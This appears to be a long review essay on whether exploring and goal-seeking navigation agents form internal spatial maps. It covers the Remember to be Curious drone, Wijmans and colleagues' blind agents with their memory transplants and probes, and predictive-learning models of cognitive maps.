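The image-only policy also had little chance to develop a long memory. According to the appendix of *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, its recurrent layer had 128 units and was trained on sequences of 20 steps, in which the agent can travel at most five metres. Training therefore did little to directly teach the network to remember what it saw in another room. A larger memory and longer training sequences might have narrowed the gap.

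The same experiments show that an agent can get a good coverage score without using a camera or memory. One comparison agent moved in a straight line until it hit something, turned by a random amount and set off again, as many robot vacuum cleaners do. It covered more ground than an agent trained with a curiosity reward, even though that agent had also learned from the human routes. The curiosity-trained agent did better than one that moved at random.

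A policy also does not necessarily depend on a map that its designers provide. Chen and colleagues compared their full policy with frontier-based exploration, a classical method that picks a point in unexplored space and plans a path to it on a grid map. The classical method covered the most ground when position estimates were accurate, but its performance fell quickly when the researchers added errors that accumulated as the agent moved. The learned policy was ahead at a noise level of 4 per cent, and at 10 per cent it still covered 117.4 square metres in 1,000 steps. The researchers also tested houses with visible doors that the agent could pass straight through but that the map showed as obstacles. This badly impaired the classical method but had little effect on the learned policy, which had evidently learned to recognize doors in the colour image and go through them despite the map.

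Chen and colleagues also tested whether exploration helps with later tasks. After 1,500 steps of exploring a new house, the agent had to reach places shown in photographs. The score for each successful trip was the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, and failed trips scored 0. Prior exploration raised the average from 0.69 to 0.87. This resembles the latent learning of Tolman's rats, but a separate program matched each photograph to a stored image and planned the route on the grid, without using the exploring policy's memory.

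*Scene Memory Transformer for Embodied Agents in Long-Horizon Tasks* (Fang, Toshev and colleagues, 2019) replaced the grid with a less structured memory. Its policy stores an encoding of every observation in the episode and chooses movements using attention, a mechanism that weighs stored items by their relevance to the current view. The policy clearly outperformed reactive policies and other memory-based policies on several tasks, including coverage. The designers impose no layout on the memory, but each entry includes the agent's position and heading at the time, which the program recalculates relative to the agent at every step. The policy therefore receives a list of visited places with coordinates, which an agent without position input would have to build for itself.

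### A drone rewarded for what it can't yet reconstruct

The drone in *Remember to be Curious* comes closer to having no map, since its policy receives no position readings and did not learn from human routes. Its reward depends on a 3D reconstruction made with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small coloured blobs. Each new frame adds blobs, and every 16 steps the program refines them using ten earlier views.

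After each movement, the program renders what the reconstruction predicts from the camera's new position. It blurs and shrinks both this picture and the real image, so that fine texture doesn't count as novelty, and computes the average squared difference e. The reward depends on whether e exceeds a threshold τ:

r = 0.5 if e > τ, otherwise a tiny penalty

The penalty is only 0.0002 per familiar view. If 200 of the 1,024 views in an episode count as new, the drone earns 100 for those and loses about 0.16 for the rest. Its reward therefore depends almost entirely on finding new views, and time spent crossing familiar rooms directly reduces that reward very little.

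This reward behaves like a first-visit reward for views, because the reconstruction keeps what the drone has already seen. The program also has the camera's exact position, so it can always tell similar corridors apart. The policy receives neither the reconstruction nor the position, so to avoid wasting time in familiar rooms, it must recognize them from images or keep some record of its own movements.

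Goli and colleagues tested the policy in 100 homes not used in training, with two starting points in each. They measured completeness, the percentage of points on a home's reachable surfaces that lie within five centimetres of something the drone has observed. For comparison, they trained two systems that build an explicit map and use it to choose where to go. Occupancy Anticipation received both depth and colour images, while Active Neural SLAM received only colour.

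| Steps | *Remember to be Curious* (no map) | Occupancy Anticipation (map, colour and depth) | Active Neural SLAM (map, colour only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 56.50% | 52.71% | 45.28% |
| 512 | 66.69% | 64.91% | 54.68% |
| 1,024 | 74.94% | 74.62% | 65.39% |

A policy without a built-in map can explore about as thoroughly as one with a map and a depth sensor. In a second collection of 86 buildings, it did better than both comparison policies, reaching 82.42 per cent against their 81.23 and 73.14.

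It is unclear whether the drone did this by making its own map. Its lead over Occupancy Anticipation shrank from 3.8 percentage points after 256 steps to 0.3 at the end. That would make sense if the drone found doorways quickly, while the explicit map helped more in finding the last unseen corners. But the agent that is ahead also has less left to find, so the shrinking lead is only weak evidence for this explanation. The systems also had different rewards. The mapping systems were rewarded for the area they added to a floor map, while the drone was rewarded for new views, which is closer to what completeness measures. Goli and colleagues observed that Active Neural SLAM with a depth sensor spent too long on local detail, and that errors in predicted maps could leave an agent stuck. Bad maps and a different reward could therefore explain much of the drone's advantage.

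### Which memory does the drone need?

Goli and colleagues removed memory from the reward and the policy separately. They first replaced the reconstruction with the standard curiosity module. The policy collapsed, and the drone spun in place or got stuck against walls. This happened with both a recurrent network and the transformer, so the policy's own memory couldn't make up for a reward that was still given for familiar views. When the reconstruction kept only the last 64 frames, the drone wandered near its starting point. It can fly at most 16 metres in that time, after which the reward counts the room it left as new again.

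Shortening the policy's memory to 16 frames, four frames or one, while keeping the full reconstruction, made exploration worse. Sixteen frames cover less than four metres of flight, or a turn of about 225 degrees, so the drone benefits from information older than that. Shortening memory can't show what form that older information takes. A recurrent network of similar size, which can in principle carry information for any length of time, also did worse than the transformer.

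In one variant, only the critic could use past frames, and the drone still explored better than when neither the actor nor the critic could. The actor in this variant responds to the current image alone, so the improvement must come from a better reactive policy.

Suppose the drone flies into a kitchen that is worth 10 if it is new and 0 if the drone has already seen it, with equal chances of each. A critic without memory predicts 5 both times, so the learning algorithm treats the same movement as much better than expected in one episode and much worse in another. A critic with memory predicts 10 when the kitchen is new and 0 when it isn't. This removes the misleading difference and lets training pick out the movements that help, such as approaching a doorway at a good angle.

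Memory can thus improve exploration even if the explorer has no map, or memory of any kind, when it acts. In the full version of the drone, the actor and critic take their input from the same layers, so a floor plan found in those layers could be one that only the critic needs.

### Collisions and apples

The drone's few collisions in the two computer-generated worlds are especially weak evidence of an internal representation because of how it moves. It can't fly sideways or backwards, and turning on the spot never causes a collision because its body is a sphere. It can hit something only by moving 25 centimetres in the direction its camera faces. The camera has a 90-degree field of view, so almost anything the drone could hit is already in view.

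The natural comparison is with the version of the policy that sees only a single frame. If it collided just as rarely in the same two worlds, memory would not explain the low collision rate. A more demanding test would blank out the camera for a few steps as the drone approached a wall it had already seen. If the drone still turned away in time, it would have to be using stored information about the wall, though this might only be its distance from the wall a moment earlier.

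The drone also learned new tasks well. In apple-picking, Goli and colleagues scattered apples far apart around a home and rewarded the drone for each one it reached. They trained the policy that had explored for 110 million steps on apple-picking for another 8 million. A second policy with the same design trained only on apple-picking for all 118 million steps. In test homes, the policy that had explored first picked more apples, and its advantage was greatest when the training homes contained few apples. The other policy tended to search only one room. The results were similar when the drone had to find the place shown in a photograph.

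This is good evidence that exploring taught the network a skill it could use elsewhere. It had learned to leave rooms, follow corridors and keep going without a reward, so it reached more apples during the later training. But a remembered map of the test homes can't have helped, because the drone had never been in them.

The photograph task could be adapted to test latent learning. The drone would first explore a new home for several hundred steps without a goal. The experimenter would then show it a photograph of either a room it had passed through or an equally distant room it had not yet reached. If it flew much more directly to the familiar room than to the unfamiliar one, it must have stored something about the familiar room before it had any reason to go there. The experimenter would still need to rule out simple backtracking, for example by opening a shorter route just before showing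 the photograph.

### The missing probe

Goli and colleagues describe the policy as forming an internal representation from images, and their project page for *Remember to be Curious* attributes the policy's flexibility to an "implicit memory" of what it has seen. The memory experiments support this insofar as they show that the policy uses information from past frames. But the researchers did not try to decode a floor plan, the drone's position or a record of visited rooms from the policy's activity.

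No published study seems to have done this yet for a policy trained only on an exploration reward and placed in buildings it has never entered. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) addresses a related question and finds that exploration improves a predictive model of a maze. In *VANDERER*, Devarakonda, Goswami and colleagues (2026) built an explorer without a geometric map, but its policy learned by imitation, and a separate database stores the views it has already seen.

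The trained weights from *Remember to be Curious* are public, including those for the versions trained on apples and photographs, so other researchers could make the missing measurement on the drone. They could first use a probe to try to recover which rooms the drone has visited and where those rooms lie relative to it, then compare the result with an untrained control. The control should keep the pretrained image network and randomize only the layers that training changed. Otherwise, researchers might mistake spatial cues already in the image features for something the drone learned by exploring. To find out whether the information can reach the actor, they would also have to retrain the version of the drone in which the actor has memory and the critic does not.

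## Do agents rewarded for reaching goals build maps?

Wijmans and colleagues made the measurement that is missing for the drone, but on agents with a different reward. They trained blind agents to walk to a given point in unfamiliar houses, then looked for a map in the agents' memory. Their study is the strongest published case for a map that emerges through training. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

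### A blind agent in an unfamiliar house

In each episode, the agent starts at a random spot in a simulated scan of a real house and is given the coordinates of a goal, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. The agent can step 25 centimetres forward, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in 2,000 steps or fewer. It has no camera and no sense of touch. At each step it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its last action, and a signal that shows when it is within half a metre of the goal. All of these readings are exact.

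The policy is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each unit carries two numbers from one step to the next, which makes up the hidden state of 3,072 numbers. Nothing in the design resembles a map, and the network had no extra task such as predicting its position. Every step except stopping earned

rₜ = (dₜ − dₜ₊₁) − 0.001

where d is the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal. Stopping at the goal earned 2.5. Over a successful trip, the progress terms add up to roughly the starting distance, whichever route the agent takes. A long route costs an extra 0.001 per step and delays the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final 2.5 is worth 0.92 from 100 steps away but only 0.33 from 200.

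The agents trained in 483 houses for about two billion steps. Chen and colleagues then tested them on 1,008 trips in 18 other houses, choosing only trips whose shortest route was at least 10 per cent longer than a straight line. They scored each trip out of 100 for path efficiency, which compares the trip with the shortest possible route.

| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9 |
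| "Bug" algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses | 94.0% | 83.0 |

The Bug algorithm, a robot navigation method, heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it gets past. Its main difficulty is choosing left or right at the wall, so Wijmans and colleagues supplied the better choice each time. The blind agent took much shorter routes without this help. Plain wall-following therefore can't explain its performance, but a better version might. A network trained in 483 houses can learn how long walls usually are and when to leave one, without keeping any record of the house it is in.

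### Collisions and long memories

The blind agents spent most of each episode close to a wall. To follow a wall without touch, an agent has to notice when a forward step has failed. A linear probe detected from the hidden state whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96 per cent. This is good evidence that the network had a collision detector, but such a detector needs very little memory, because the agent has hit something if it has just tried to move forward and its position has barely changed.

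The researchers tested how far back the useful information went by rebuilding the hidden state at each step from only the last k observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached its goal. Performance kept rising until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The researchers also trained new networks with limited memory, which did better than the original network under the same limit. But even with 256 steps, the longest memory they could train, the new networks performed worse than the network with unlimited memory.

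The agent didn't need this long memory for path integration, because it was given its position at every step. It must have used something else from earlier in the trip, though not necessarily the layout of the house. For example, an agent that follows a wall around a large obstacle may circle forever unless it remembers a single position, the point where it first met the wall, possibly for hundreds of steps.

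### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues next tested whether one agent's memory could help another. They modelled the experiment on Emil Menzel's from 1973, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

In the version for networks, a first agent walks from a start S to a goal T in a house that neither agent has entered before. The program then copies the first agent's final hidden state into a second agent of the same design, which starts at S with the same goal. The second agent was trained separately, with the same reward, on trips that began with a memory copied from another agent. No training signal passed back to the first agent, so it was not trained to store anything for the second. Anything specific to the house in the second agent's starting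 memory must have come from the first agent's trip.

With the borrowed memory, the second agent reached a path efficiency of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. At the time, the best agents with a colour camera and a depth sensor scored about 84.

Two controls measured how much of the gain came from the memory. In one, the second agent started with a hidden state of all zeros. In the other, it started with the hidden state of an untrained network that the program had moved along the first agent's path. The second agent scored 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory than in either control, so the controls must have scored about 72. The memory's effect should therefore be judged by comparing 85 with 72 rather than with 62.9. Part of the gap between 62.9 and 72 arises because the second agent skipped the trips on which the first had failed. Leaving those out would raise the first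 agent's score to about 66 (62.9/0.951).

The untrained network received the same positions in the same order, but its hidden state was no more useful than zeros. Training evidently taught the first agent's network to store information about the trip in a usable form.

The second agent saved distance mainly by skipping detours. The researchers marked detours by hand in 216 of the first agent's trips, counting any stretch of path that roughly formed a loop. About 62 per cent of trips had at least one, and the average detour lasted 101 steps. They also measured how far the points on the first agent's path lay from the second agent's path, and subtracted the same measure taken in reverse. This difference is large when the first path contains loops that the second one skips. It was 0.52 with the trained agent's memory, 0.21 with an empty memory and 0.23 with an untrained network's memory.

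The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never touched. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was an average of 0.32 metres from the first agent's path. Wijmans and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory contains inferences about unexplored space. But 0.32 metres is little more than one step, so the second agent may have just cut the corners of a remembered route.

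The memory was just as useful for going from T back to S. The researchers then blanked out the position sensor and retrained the second agent with a modified reward. It could still complete many trips of up to five metres using only the borrowed memory and its own past actions.

The transplant shows more than a decoder could, because the transplanted information guided another agent's movements. But the second agent had learned to use that information in its own training, so the first agent may not have used it in the same way. The results could also be explained without a map of the house. A list of positions along the way from S to T, with the loops removed, would work in both directions and allow small shortcuts. Researchers could test whether the first agent stored more than a route by shutting a door on the direct path, or by sending the second agent to a side room that the first had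 entered only on a detour.

### A floor plan and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw an occupancy grid of the house from the agent's final hidden state. The grid covered only the area within 2.5 metres of places the agent had reached. They scored each grid by its overlap with the true one. Overlap here is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. Over 5,000 trips in new houses, the average overlap was 32.5 per cent for the trained agent and 12.5 per cent for the untrained control. For two regions of 100 cells each, these scores correspond to about 49 and 22 shared cells.

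Some of the grids correctly included places the agent had not visited. For instance, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder could draw a second, parallel wall, making a corridor. The researchers point out that such predictions also depend on regularities in how houses are built. The decoder could have learned these regularities itself, since it trained on many houses.

An agent's path also reveals a lot of free floor, because everywhere it has walked must be free. A decoder could therefore recover a partial floor plan from a network that remembered only its path. Giving a decoder the exact path instead of the hidden state would show how much of the 32.5 per cent memory of the path explains.

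Other decoders estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders that received a hidden state from a different trip. The decoders were less accurate for positions on detours. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what matters for reaching the goal. This is consistent with the transplant, in which the second agent skipped the detours.

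Their error measure may exaggerate the effect, however. They divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions, which is often short when the agent has just gone round a loop. An error of one metre counts as 0.2 if the past position is five metres away, but as 0.5 if it is two metres away. Comparing the errors in metres would show how much the agent forgets.

### Why sight might prevent a map

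The researchers repeated the decoding with an agent that had a depth camera as well as the position sensor, and got contradictory results. They could not usefully repeat the transplant, because this agent already took nearly the shortest routes and a transplanted memory could hardly improve them.

| Measure | Trained agent with depth camera | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
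| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of free cells that the decoder gets right and the share of blocked cells that it gets right. An example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose 43 of every 100 cells are free, and a decoder marks all 100 as free. Its overlap for free cells is 43 per cent, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The untrained control's scores are close to these, so its higher overlap need not mean that its hidden state contained more of the layout. The trained agent's 61.8 per cent suggests some information about walls, but not a detailed plan. Wijmans and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. (The overlap scores can't be compared with those of the blind agents, because the test houses came from a different collection.)

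They conjecture that a network learns to build a map only if the task has no easier solution. An agent with a depth camera can see a doorway and head for it, while a blind agent has to find walls by bumping into them and remember where they are to avoid hitting them again. A sighted agent might also keep a sparser record, such as a topological map, and use its camera for the details. A decoder trained to mark cells as free or blocked could easily miss such a record.

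Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) suggest a different obstacle in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*. They tested several recurrent networks, including the LSTM, and found that the networks remembered the order of observations well but were poor at combining observations from changing viewpoints. If an agent turns 90 degrees left, a table that was two metres ahead is now two metres to its right, so a network that stores objects relative to the agent has to update all of them at every turn. The blind agents could avoid this problem because their sensor gave every position relative to the same starting point, so a wall's position stayed the same as they moved.

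Yang and colleagues designed a recurrent unit that learns these updates more easily. It improved long-range navigation by 23.5 per cent over standard recurrent networks, which suggests that poor spatial memory had limited those networks.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. If sighted agents lack a map because they have an easier solution, shortening the camera's range should make a map easier to decode from the same LSTM. If the LSTM is the obstacle, replacing it with the new unit should make a map easier to decode even at the camera's full range.

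Wijmans and colleagues compare their finding to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar structures, and suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation. Wijmans makes a broader claim in Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023): "Mammals build maps, insects build maps, and now AI agents build maps." Biologists still dispute whether insects build maps. The depth-camera result also weakens the claim about AI agents, because agents with depth cameras navigated more efficiently than blind ones, yet the decoder could not clearly recover a map from them.

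### A robot in a real building

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied the memory of a physical robot over 262 trips. The robot received colour camera images, distance readings from depth sensors, and two estimates of its position relative to the start. Its policy was a recurrent network trained in simulation for 500 million steps, again with a reward for reducing the length of the shortest route to the goal. The network had an extra output that learned to predict where the goal lay relative to the robot, so training directly required it to learn some spatial information. In four rounds of 20 trips in a real building, the robot reached 92.5 per cent of its goals.

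Janny and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct an occupancy grid from the robot's hidden state, covering the three-by-three-metre square around the robot. They report that the grids matched the building very well, even near doors and glass walls, but had large errors in the sensors' blind spots. They present the accuracy as a heat map rather than a single number and report no untrained control.

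The result is weaker evidence for a map than it looks, because the robot's distance sensors cover much of that small square at any moment, and the hidden state may contain little more than the latest readings. The study also shows a plan of the whole building, but the researchers assembled it from many of these squares, using the robot's estimated positions to place them, so the robot's memory may never have held the whole plan at once.

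Another probe predicted the robot's position over the next 20 steps, or about six seconds. Its average error was 0.77 metres from the hidden state alone, and 0.44 metres when it also received the goal and the action just before each predicted position. Janny and colleagues see this as evidence of plans over a short to medium horizon. In the blind agents, similar predictions beat chance ten steps ahead but not further ahead.

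The researchers also tested the robot with its hidden state erased at regular intervals, restating the goal relative to its current position each time. The success rate fell from 100 per cent to 85 with erasures every 30 seconds, and to 75 with erasures every three seconds. Each setting had at most 20 trips, so a single trip changes the rate by at least 5 points. Still, the robot reached most of its goals with no more than three seconds of memory, whereas the blind agents benefited from up to 1,000 steps of memory. This fits the conjecture that good sensors remove much of the need for a map.

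The robot did badly when it needed to plan far ahead. One goal was close in a straight line but could only be reached by a long route, and the robot never reached it. Janny and colleagues also describe "tunnel vision", in which the robot tried routes that a person could quickly see were blocked. They found no evidence of correct long-term plans.

### What carries over to explorers

The position sensor gave the blind agents much of what they needed for a map. Every collision came with exact coordinates, so the network only had to store them. An explorer with a camera and no position sensor first has to work out where it is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents in that situation in ForageWorld, and linear decoders could recover the agents' position only when an extra task had trained the network to predict it. The blind agents are therefore good evidence that a general-purpose memory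 can store a layout, but weak evidence that it would do so without a position sensor.

Their reward also supplied spatial information during training. Suppose the goal is one metre away on the other side of a wall, and the nearest door is four metres to the left. A step to the left shortens the walkable route by about 25 centimetres and earns roughly 0.249, while a step into the wall loses 0.001. A reward based on straight-line distance would penalize the step to the left. The training program can measure the walkable route because it has the true floor plan. A first-visit reward gives much less detailed feedback about how to get round walls, because it indicates only that a place is new, with no hint of the way to places the agent hasn't reached. In tests, the agent acts without a reward, so neither kind could reveal the layout of a new house.

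Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, trained agents that earned a reward of 1 only when they reached a hidden goal. The agents saw the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight and had no position sensor. Units in the recurrent layer still came to respond consistently to particular locations early in training.

Even so, the agents didn't always make good use of a shortcut. A wall in the maze was open in some training episodes and closed in others. By the end of training, agents trained with it open in 10 per cent of episodes went through it only about half the time, while those trained with it open in 30 per cent or more nearly always did. The maze was otherwise the same in every episode, so the network could store its layout in the weights, and the view alone was often enough to identify the agent's location. The study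 can't show whether such agents would map a new building, but it shows that activity tied to location can develop well before an agent chooses its routes flexibly.

A goal-seeker and an explorer should differ most in what they remember about detours. Once a goal-seeker has backed out of a dead end, it needs to remember only that the goal isn't that way. An explorer rewarded for first visits has more reason to remember the places inside the dead end, because it won't be rewarded for visiting them again in that episode. If it forgets them, it may waste time going back.

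Researchers could test this by training two blind agents with the same LSTM and position sensor, one with the progress reward and the other with a first-visit reward. The training houses would need loops so that the explorer couldn't rely on wall-following alone. They could then feed both networks the same recorded paths through new houses and train decoders to recover past positions, measuring the error in metres. If having a goal causes the forgetting, the goal-seeker's decoder should do worse on detours than on the rest of the path, and this gap should be smaller or absent for the explorer. If the gap is the same for both, the forgetting probably comes from the network or the shape of the paths.

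Researchers could also test this prediction through behaviour, by transplanting each agent's memory into a second agent. The explorer's memory should help the second agent go directly to any room the explorer had entered, including rooms at the end of a detour, while the goal-seeker's memory should help mainly on the way to the goal-seeker's own goal.

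## Does spatial structure come from the reward, from prediction or from the experience?

An exploring agent may have a floor plan in its memory because the exploration reward trained the network to store one. The plan could also come from a prediction loss (the error that training reduces when a network learns to predict its observations) or from the wider experience that exploring brings. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one while holding the other two fixed.

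### Changing only the experience

In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues varied how an agent moved while keeping its network's learning task the same. The agent explored a simulated version of the 127-place tree maze that Rosenberg and colleagues built for mice. At each step it went left, right or back, and one dead end always contained water.

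Before each move, a recurrent network uses its hidden state h, the current place x and the intended action a to predict the coming move as a probability distribution over 16 latent numbers, z. After the move, it computes a second distribution using the place where the agent arrived. Training makes the two distributions more similar and teaches the network to predict the next place and the chance of finding water there.

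When exploring, the agent favours actions with a high expected information gain:

EIG(x, a) = H[p(z | h, a, x)] − E H[q(z | h, a, x′)]

Here p is the guess before the move, q is the distribution after it, and H is entropy. E averages over the network's predicted next places x′. If seeing the next place would shrink the standard deviation of one latent number from 0.8 to 0.2, that number adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the gain.

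When seeking water, the agent follows a value map instead. The program averages the network's recent water predictions for each place and spreads these values along the passages the agent has recently used. The agent then moves to the neighbouring place with the highest value. At each exploratory step, it switches to seeking water with probability p. It continues until it reaches the water, then explores for at least seven steps. With p = 0 it only explores, and with p = 0.05 it takes an average of 20 exploratory steps before switching.

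Shilova and colleagues ran 30 agents with different random seeds for each value of p. As p rose, the agents visited fewer branches and predicted the results of their moves less accurately. They reached the water fastest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05. Pure explorers learned the maze best but had no reason to go back to the water. Agents with a high p followed unfinished value maps and often failed to learn which dead end held the water.

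The researchers then measured how the latent states were arranged, using three measures:

- **Spatial alignment** is |Spearman(PC₁(z), depth)|, computed over a stretch in which the agent moves steadily inwards or outwards. PC₁ is the direction in which the latent states vary most, and depth is the number of moves from the entrance. A score of 1 means that the states lie in order of depth along that direction.
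- **Transition consistency** is the share of a latent state's nearest neighbours that come from moves in the same direction, inwards or outwards. If nine of ten neighbours match, the score is 0.9.
- **Tortuosity** is the length of the path through the latent states divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A straight path scores 1, and a path with two equal legs at a right angle scores 1.41.

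The exploratory agents did better on all three measures, with higher alignment and consistency and lower tortuosity. Every agent had the same network and loss, so this is good evidence that broader experience can produce a more orderly representation.

This is weaker evidence for a map. A latent state that recorded only the agent's depth and whether it was heading in or out could score perfectly on all three measures without distinguishing the left half of the maze from the right. The network encodes more than that, since it predicts the next place. But it receives the agent's current place as input, so it could learn the result of each of the maze's 252 possible moves separately. A network that received camera images instead would first have to infer the agent's location from them.

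The study also can't show what a network learns from an exploration reward. The agent uses information gain to choose actions, but the loss doesn't include it, so all the network's spatial knowledge comes from learning to predict places and water.

### Learning from someone else's journey

A network can also learn from paths that it didn't choose. Shilova and colleagues trained a separate copy of their network on the recorded path of each thirsty mouse in the real maze, keeping the trips in their original order. They scored how evenly each mouse had spread its visits:

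E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 127

Here pᵢ is the share of visits to place i. A mouse that visited all 127 places equally often would score 1. The copies trained on more even paths did better on all three measures of latent geometry. Those trained on the paths of the least exploratory mice had geometries like those of mildly reward-driven agents.

All the copies had the same design and loss, so the differences between them should come mainly from the paths. But the researchers did not assign the paths to the mice, and an exploratory mouse may differ in other ways, such as how often it turns back halfway. The result therefore doesn't show that evenness itself helped.

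Abrate, Muessig and colleagues (2026), in *From Movement to Cognitive Maps*, controlled the paths directly. They simulated how rats move at four stages of growth, labelled crawl, walk, run and adult. A recurrent network with 500 units received a coarse panoramic view and the rat's velocity and turning speed, and learned to predict the next view. When the network trained on the four stages in order, its units became increasingly tuned to location, and a decoder could recover the rat's position more accurately.

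The same total amount of training on crawling alone failed to produce these spatial representations. This may be because a crawling animal's view barely changes, which makes prediction too easy. The researchers tested this by spacing the crawling frames up to three seconds apart, so the view changed about as much as for adults. The spatial representation was still weaker than after training on the normal stages. The stages differ in speed, turning and closeness to walls, so it is unclear which of these matters most. But the experiment shows that a prediction loss is not enough if the data come from too limited a range of movement.

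### Why prediction can produce a layout

These experiments kept the prediction loss and varied the movement. *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) kept the movement the same and varied the loss. Its simplest network plays a card game on a five-by-five grid. Each of the 25 places has its own random set of cards, so the cards contain no information about which places are neighbours. The network receives the current cards and a move (north, south, east, west or stay) and has to predict the next cards.

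It could memorize the 125 combinations of place and move separately. Instead, its hidden activity came to form a grid like the real one. The mathematics shows why. The hidden activity for place s and action a is

x = tanh(wₛ + wₐ + b)

where wₛ and wₐ are learned vectors for the place and the action, and b is a constant vector. Suppose that place s′ is just north of s. Going north from s and staying put in s′ both lead to the cards of s′. If training gives these two cases the same hidden activity, then

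wₛ′ − wₛ = w_north − w_stay

The right-hand side is the same wherever the agent starts, so every step north shifts the place vector by the same amount. Similar equations hold for the other directions, so the places form a grid.

The loss doesn't require the network to give both cases the same activity. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) studied a similar task in deep linear networks, where infinitely many solutions predict perfectly. Training still consistently produced highly ordered solutions, which suggests that the learning process itself favours them.

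Recanatesi and colleagues then had an agent wander at random through a square arena of 64 by 64 cells, with five sensors that measured the colour and distance of the walls. A recurrent network that learned to predict the next readings developed units that responded to particular locations. When the researchers trained the same type of network on the same inputs to reproduce the current readings instead, its units didn't appear to become tuned to location. A comparison of 50 smaller networks of each type gave the same overall result.

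This is a clean test of prediction, because the experience was the same and there was no reward. However, the network received each movement as a compass direction, so it only had to add up the moves to track its position, without working out which way it was facing. The researchers also note that the advantage of prediction holds at least for linear measures, so the other networks may still store location in a less accessible form.

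Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, trained a network without movement signals. The network learned to predict the next image from the preceding ones as an agent followed the shortest paths between random points in a Minecraft world of 40 by 65 units. A decoder could then locate the agent to within 7.3 units in more than 80 per cent of cases. For an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs single images, the corresponding distance was 13.1 units.

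A second world had a circular corridor with two identical red rooms. The autoencoder did not distinguish the rooms, but the predictive network did, and a decoder located the agent with an average error of only 0.071 units. Gornet and Thomson conclude that prediction is necessary for recovering the map, and prove that no decoder can distinguish two places from single images if those images are identical.

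That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison changed both the task and the available memory. The predictive network saw a sequence of images, while the autoencoder saw one at a time. The theorem shows that an agent needs information from outside the current image, but a network with memory might also retain that information when trained on a reward. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents without any prediction loss, and these agents still stored some of a house's layout, although they had a position sensor.

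### One step ahead or many

A network can have units tuned to location without having a map. In *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*, Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues (2024) compared several forms of predictive learning in recurrent and other networks. All the networks developed tuned units, but only some could also generate plausible journeys through the environment without sensory input, much as the hippocampus replays routes while an animal rests. These networks had recurrent connections, received head direction as input, and learned to predict several steps ahead. Their possible activity patterns formed a continuous surface that reflected the shape of the environment.

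In *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation*, Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues (2025) again found that predicting a sequence produced such a surface, while predicting only the next step did not. They also found that a network needed less sensory data if it predicted by simulating the coming steps one after another.

A likely reason is that consecutive images overlap heavily. A network can often predict the next view of a hallway by slightly enlarging the current one, but predicting the view after two turns requires information about what is around the corner. This matters for curiosity rewards because the standard forward model predicts only one step ahead.

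A predictive network can also supply the reward for an exploring agent. Du, Halawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Model of the Hippocampus Supports Exploratory Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took a recurrent network that had already learned to predict sensory sequences and used its prediction error to reward a separate actor-critic agent. The agent spent significantly more time within three units of a new object than a randomly moving agent did. It also visited new rooms more often.

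Here the representation came before the exploration reward, so the reward can't have created it. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent needed a map-like representation. Any predictor that does badly on unfamiliar views, even one with no spatial structure, might lead an agent to new objects. Using the error of a predictor with no spatial structure as the reward would be a more informative comparison than random movement.

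Peyrache (2026), in *Building and Using a Cognitive Map*, describes a model with ambiguous views in which access to a predictive network's activity let a reward-learning component learn quickly and adapt flexibly. So a policy can benefit from spatial information that its own reward did not produce.

### How the manner of exploring affects later learning

Some predictive representations depend on the agent's habits as well as on the layout. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng used this property to model Tolman's latent learning. A successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place in the future:

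M(s, a, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ × (1 if sₜ = s′, otherwise 0)]

The agent is in place s and takes action a, and the sum counts its visits to s′, with later visits worth less. Multiplying each entry by the reward R at that place gives the value of the action:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

An agent that has explored without food therefore only has to learn where the food is. It doesn't have to learn the maze again.

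The entries depend on how the agent moves, even when the rooms stay the same. The row of five rooms gives an example, with γ = 0.9 and trips that end when the agent reaches room 5. For a step right from room 3, the entry for room 5 is 0.81 if the agent always continues right, but about 0.58 if it moves left or right at random after that first step.

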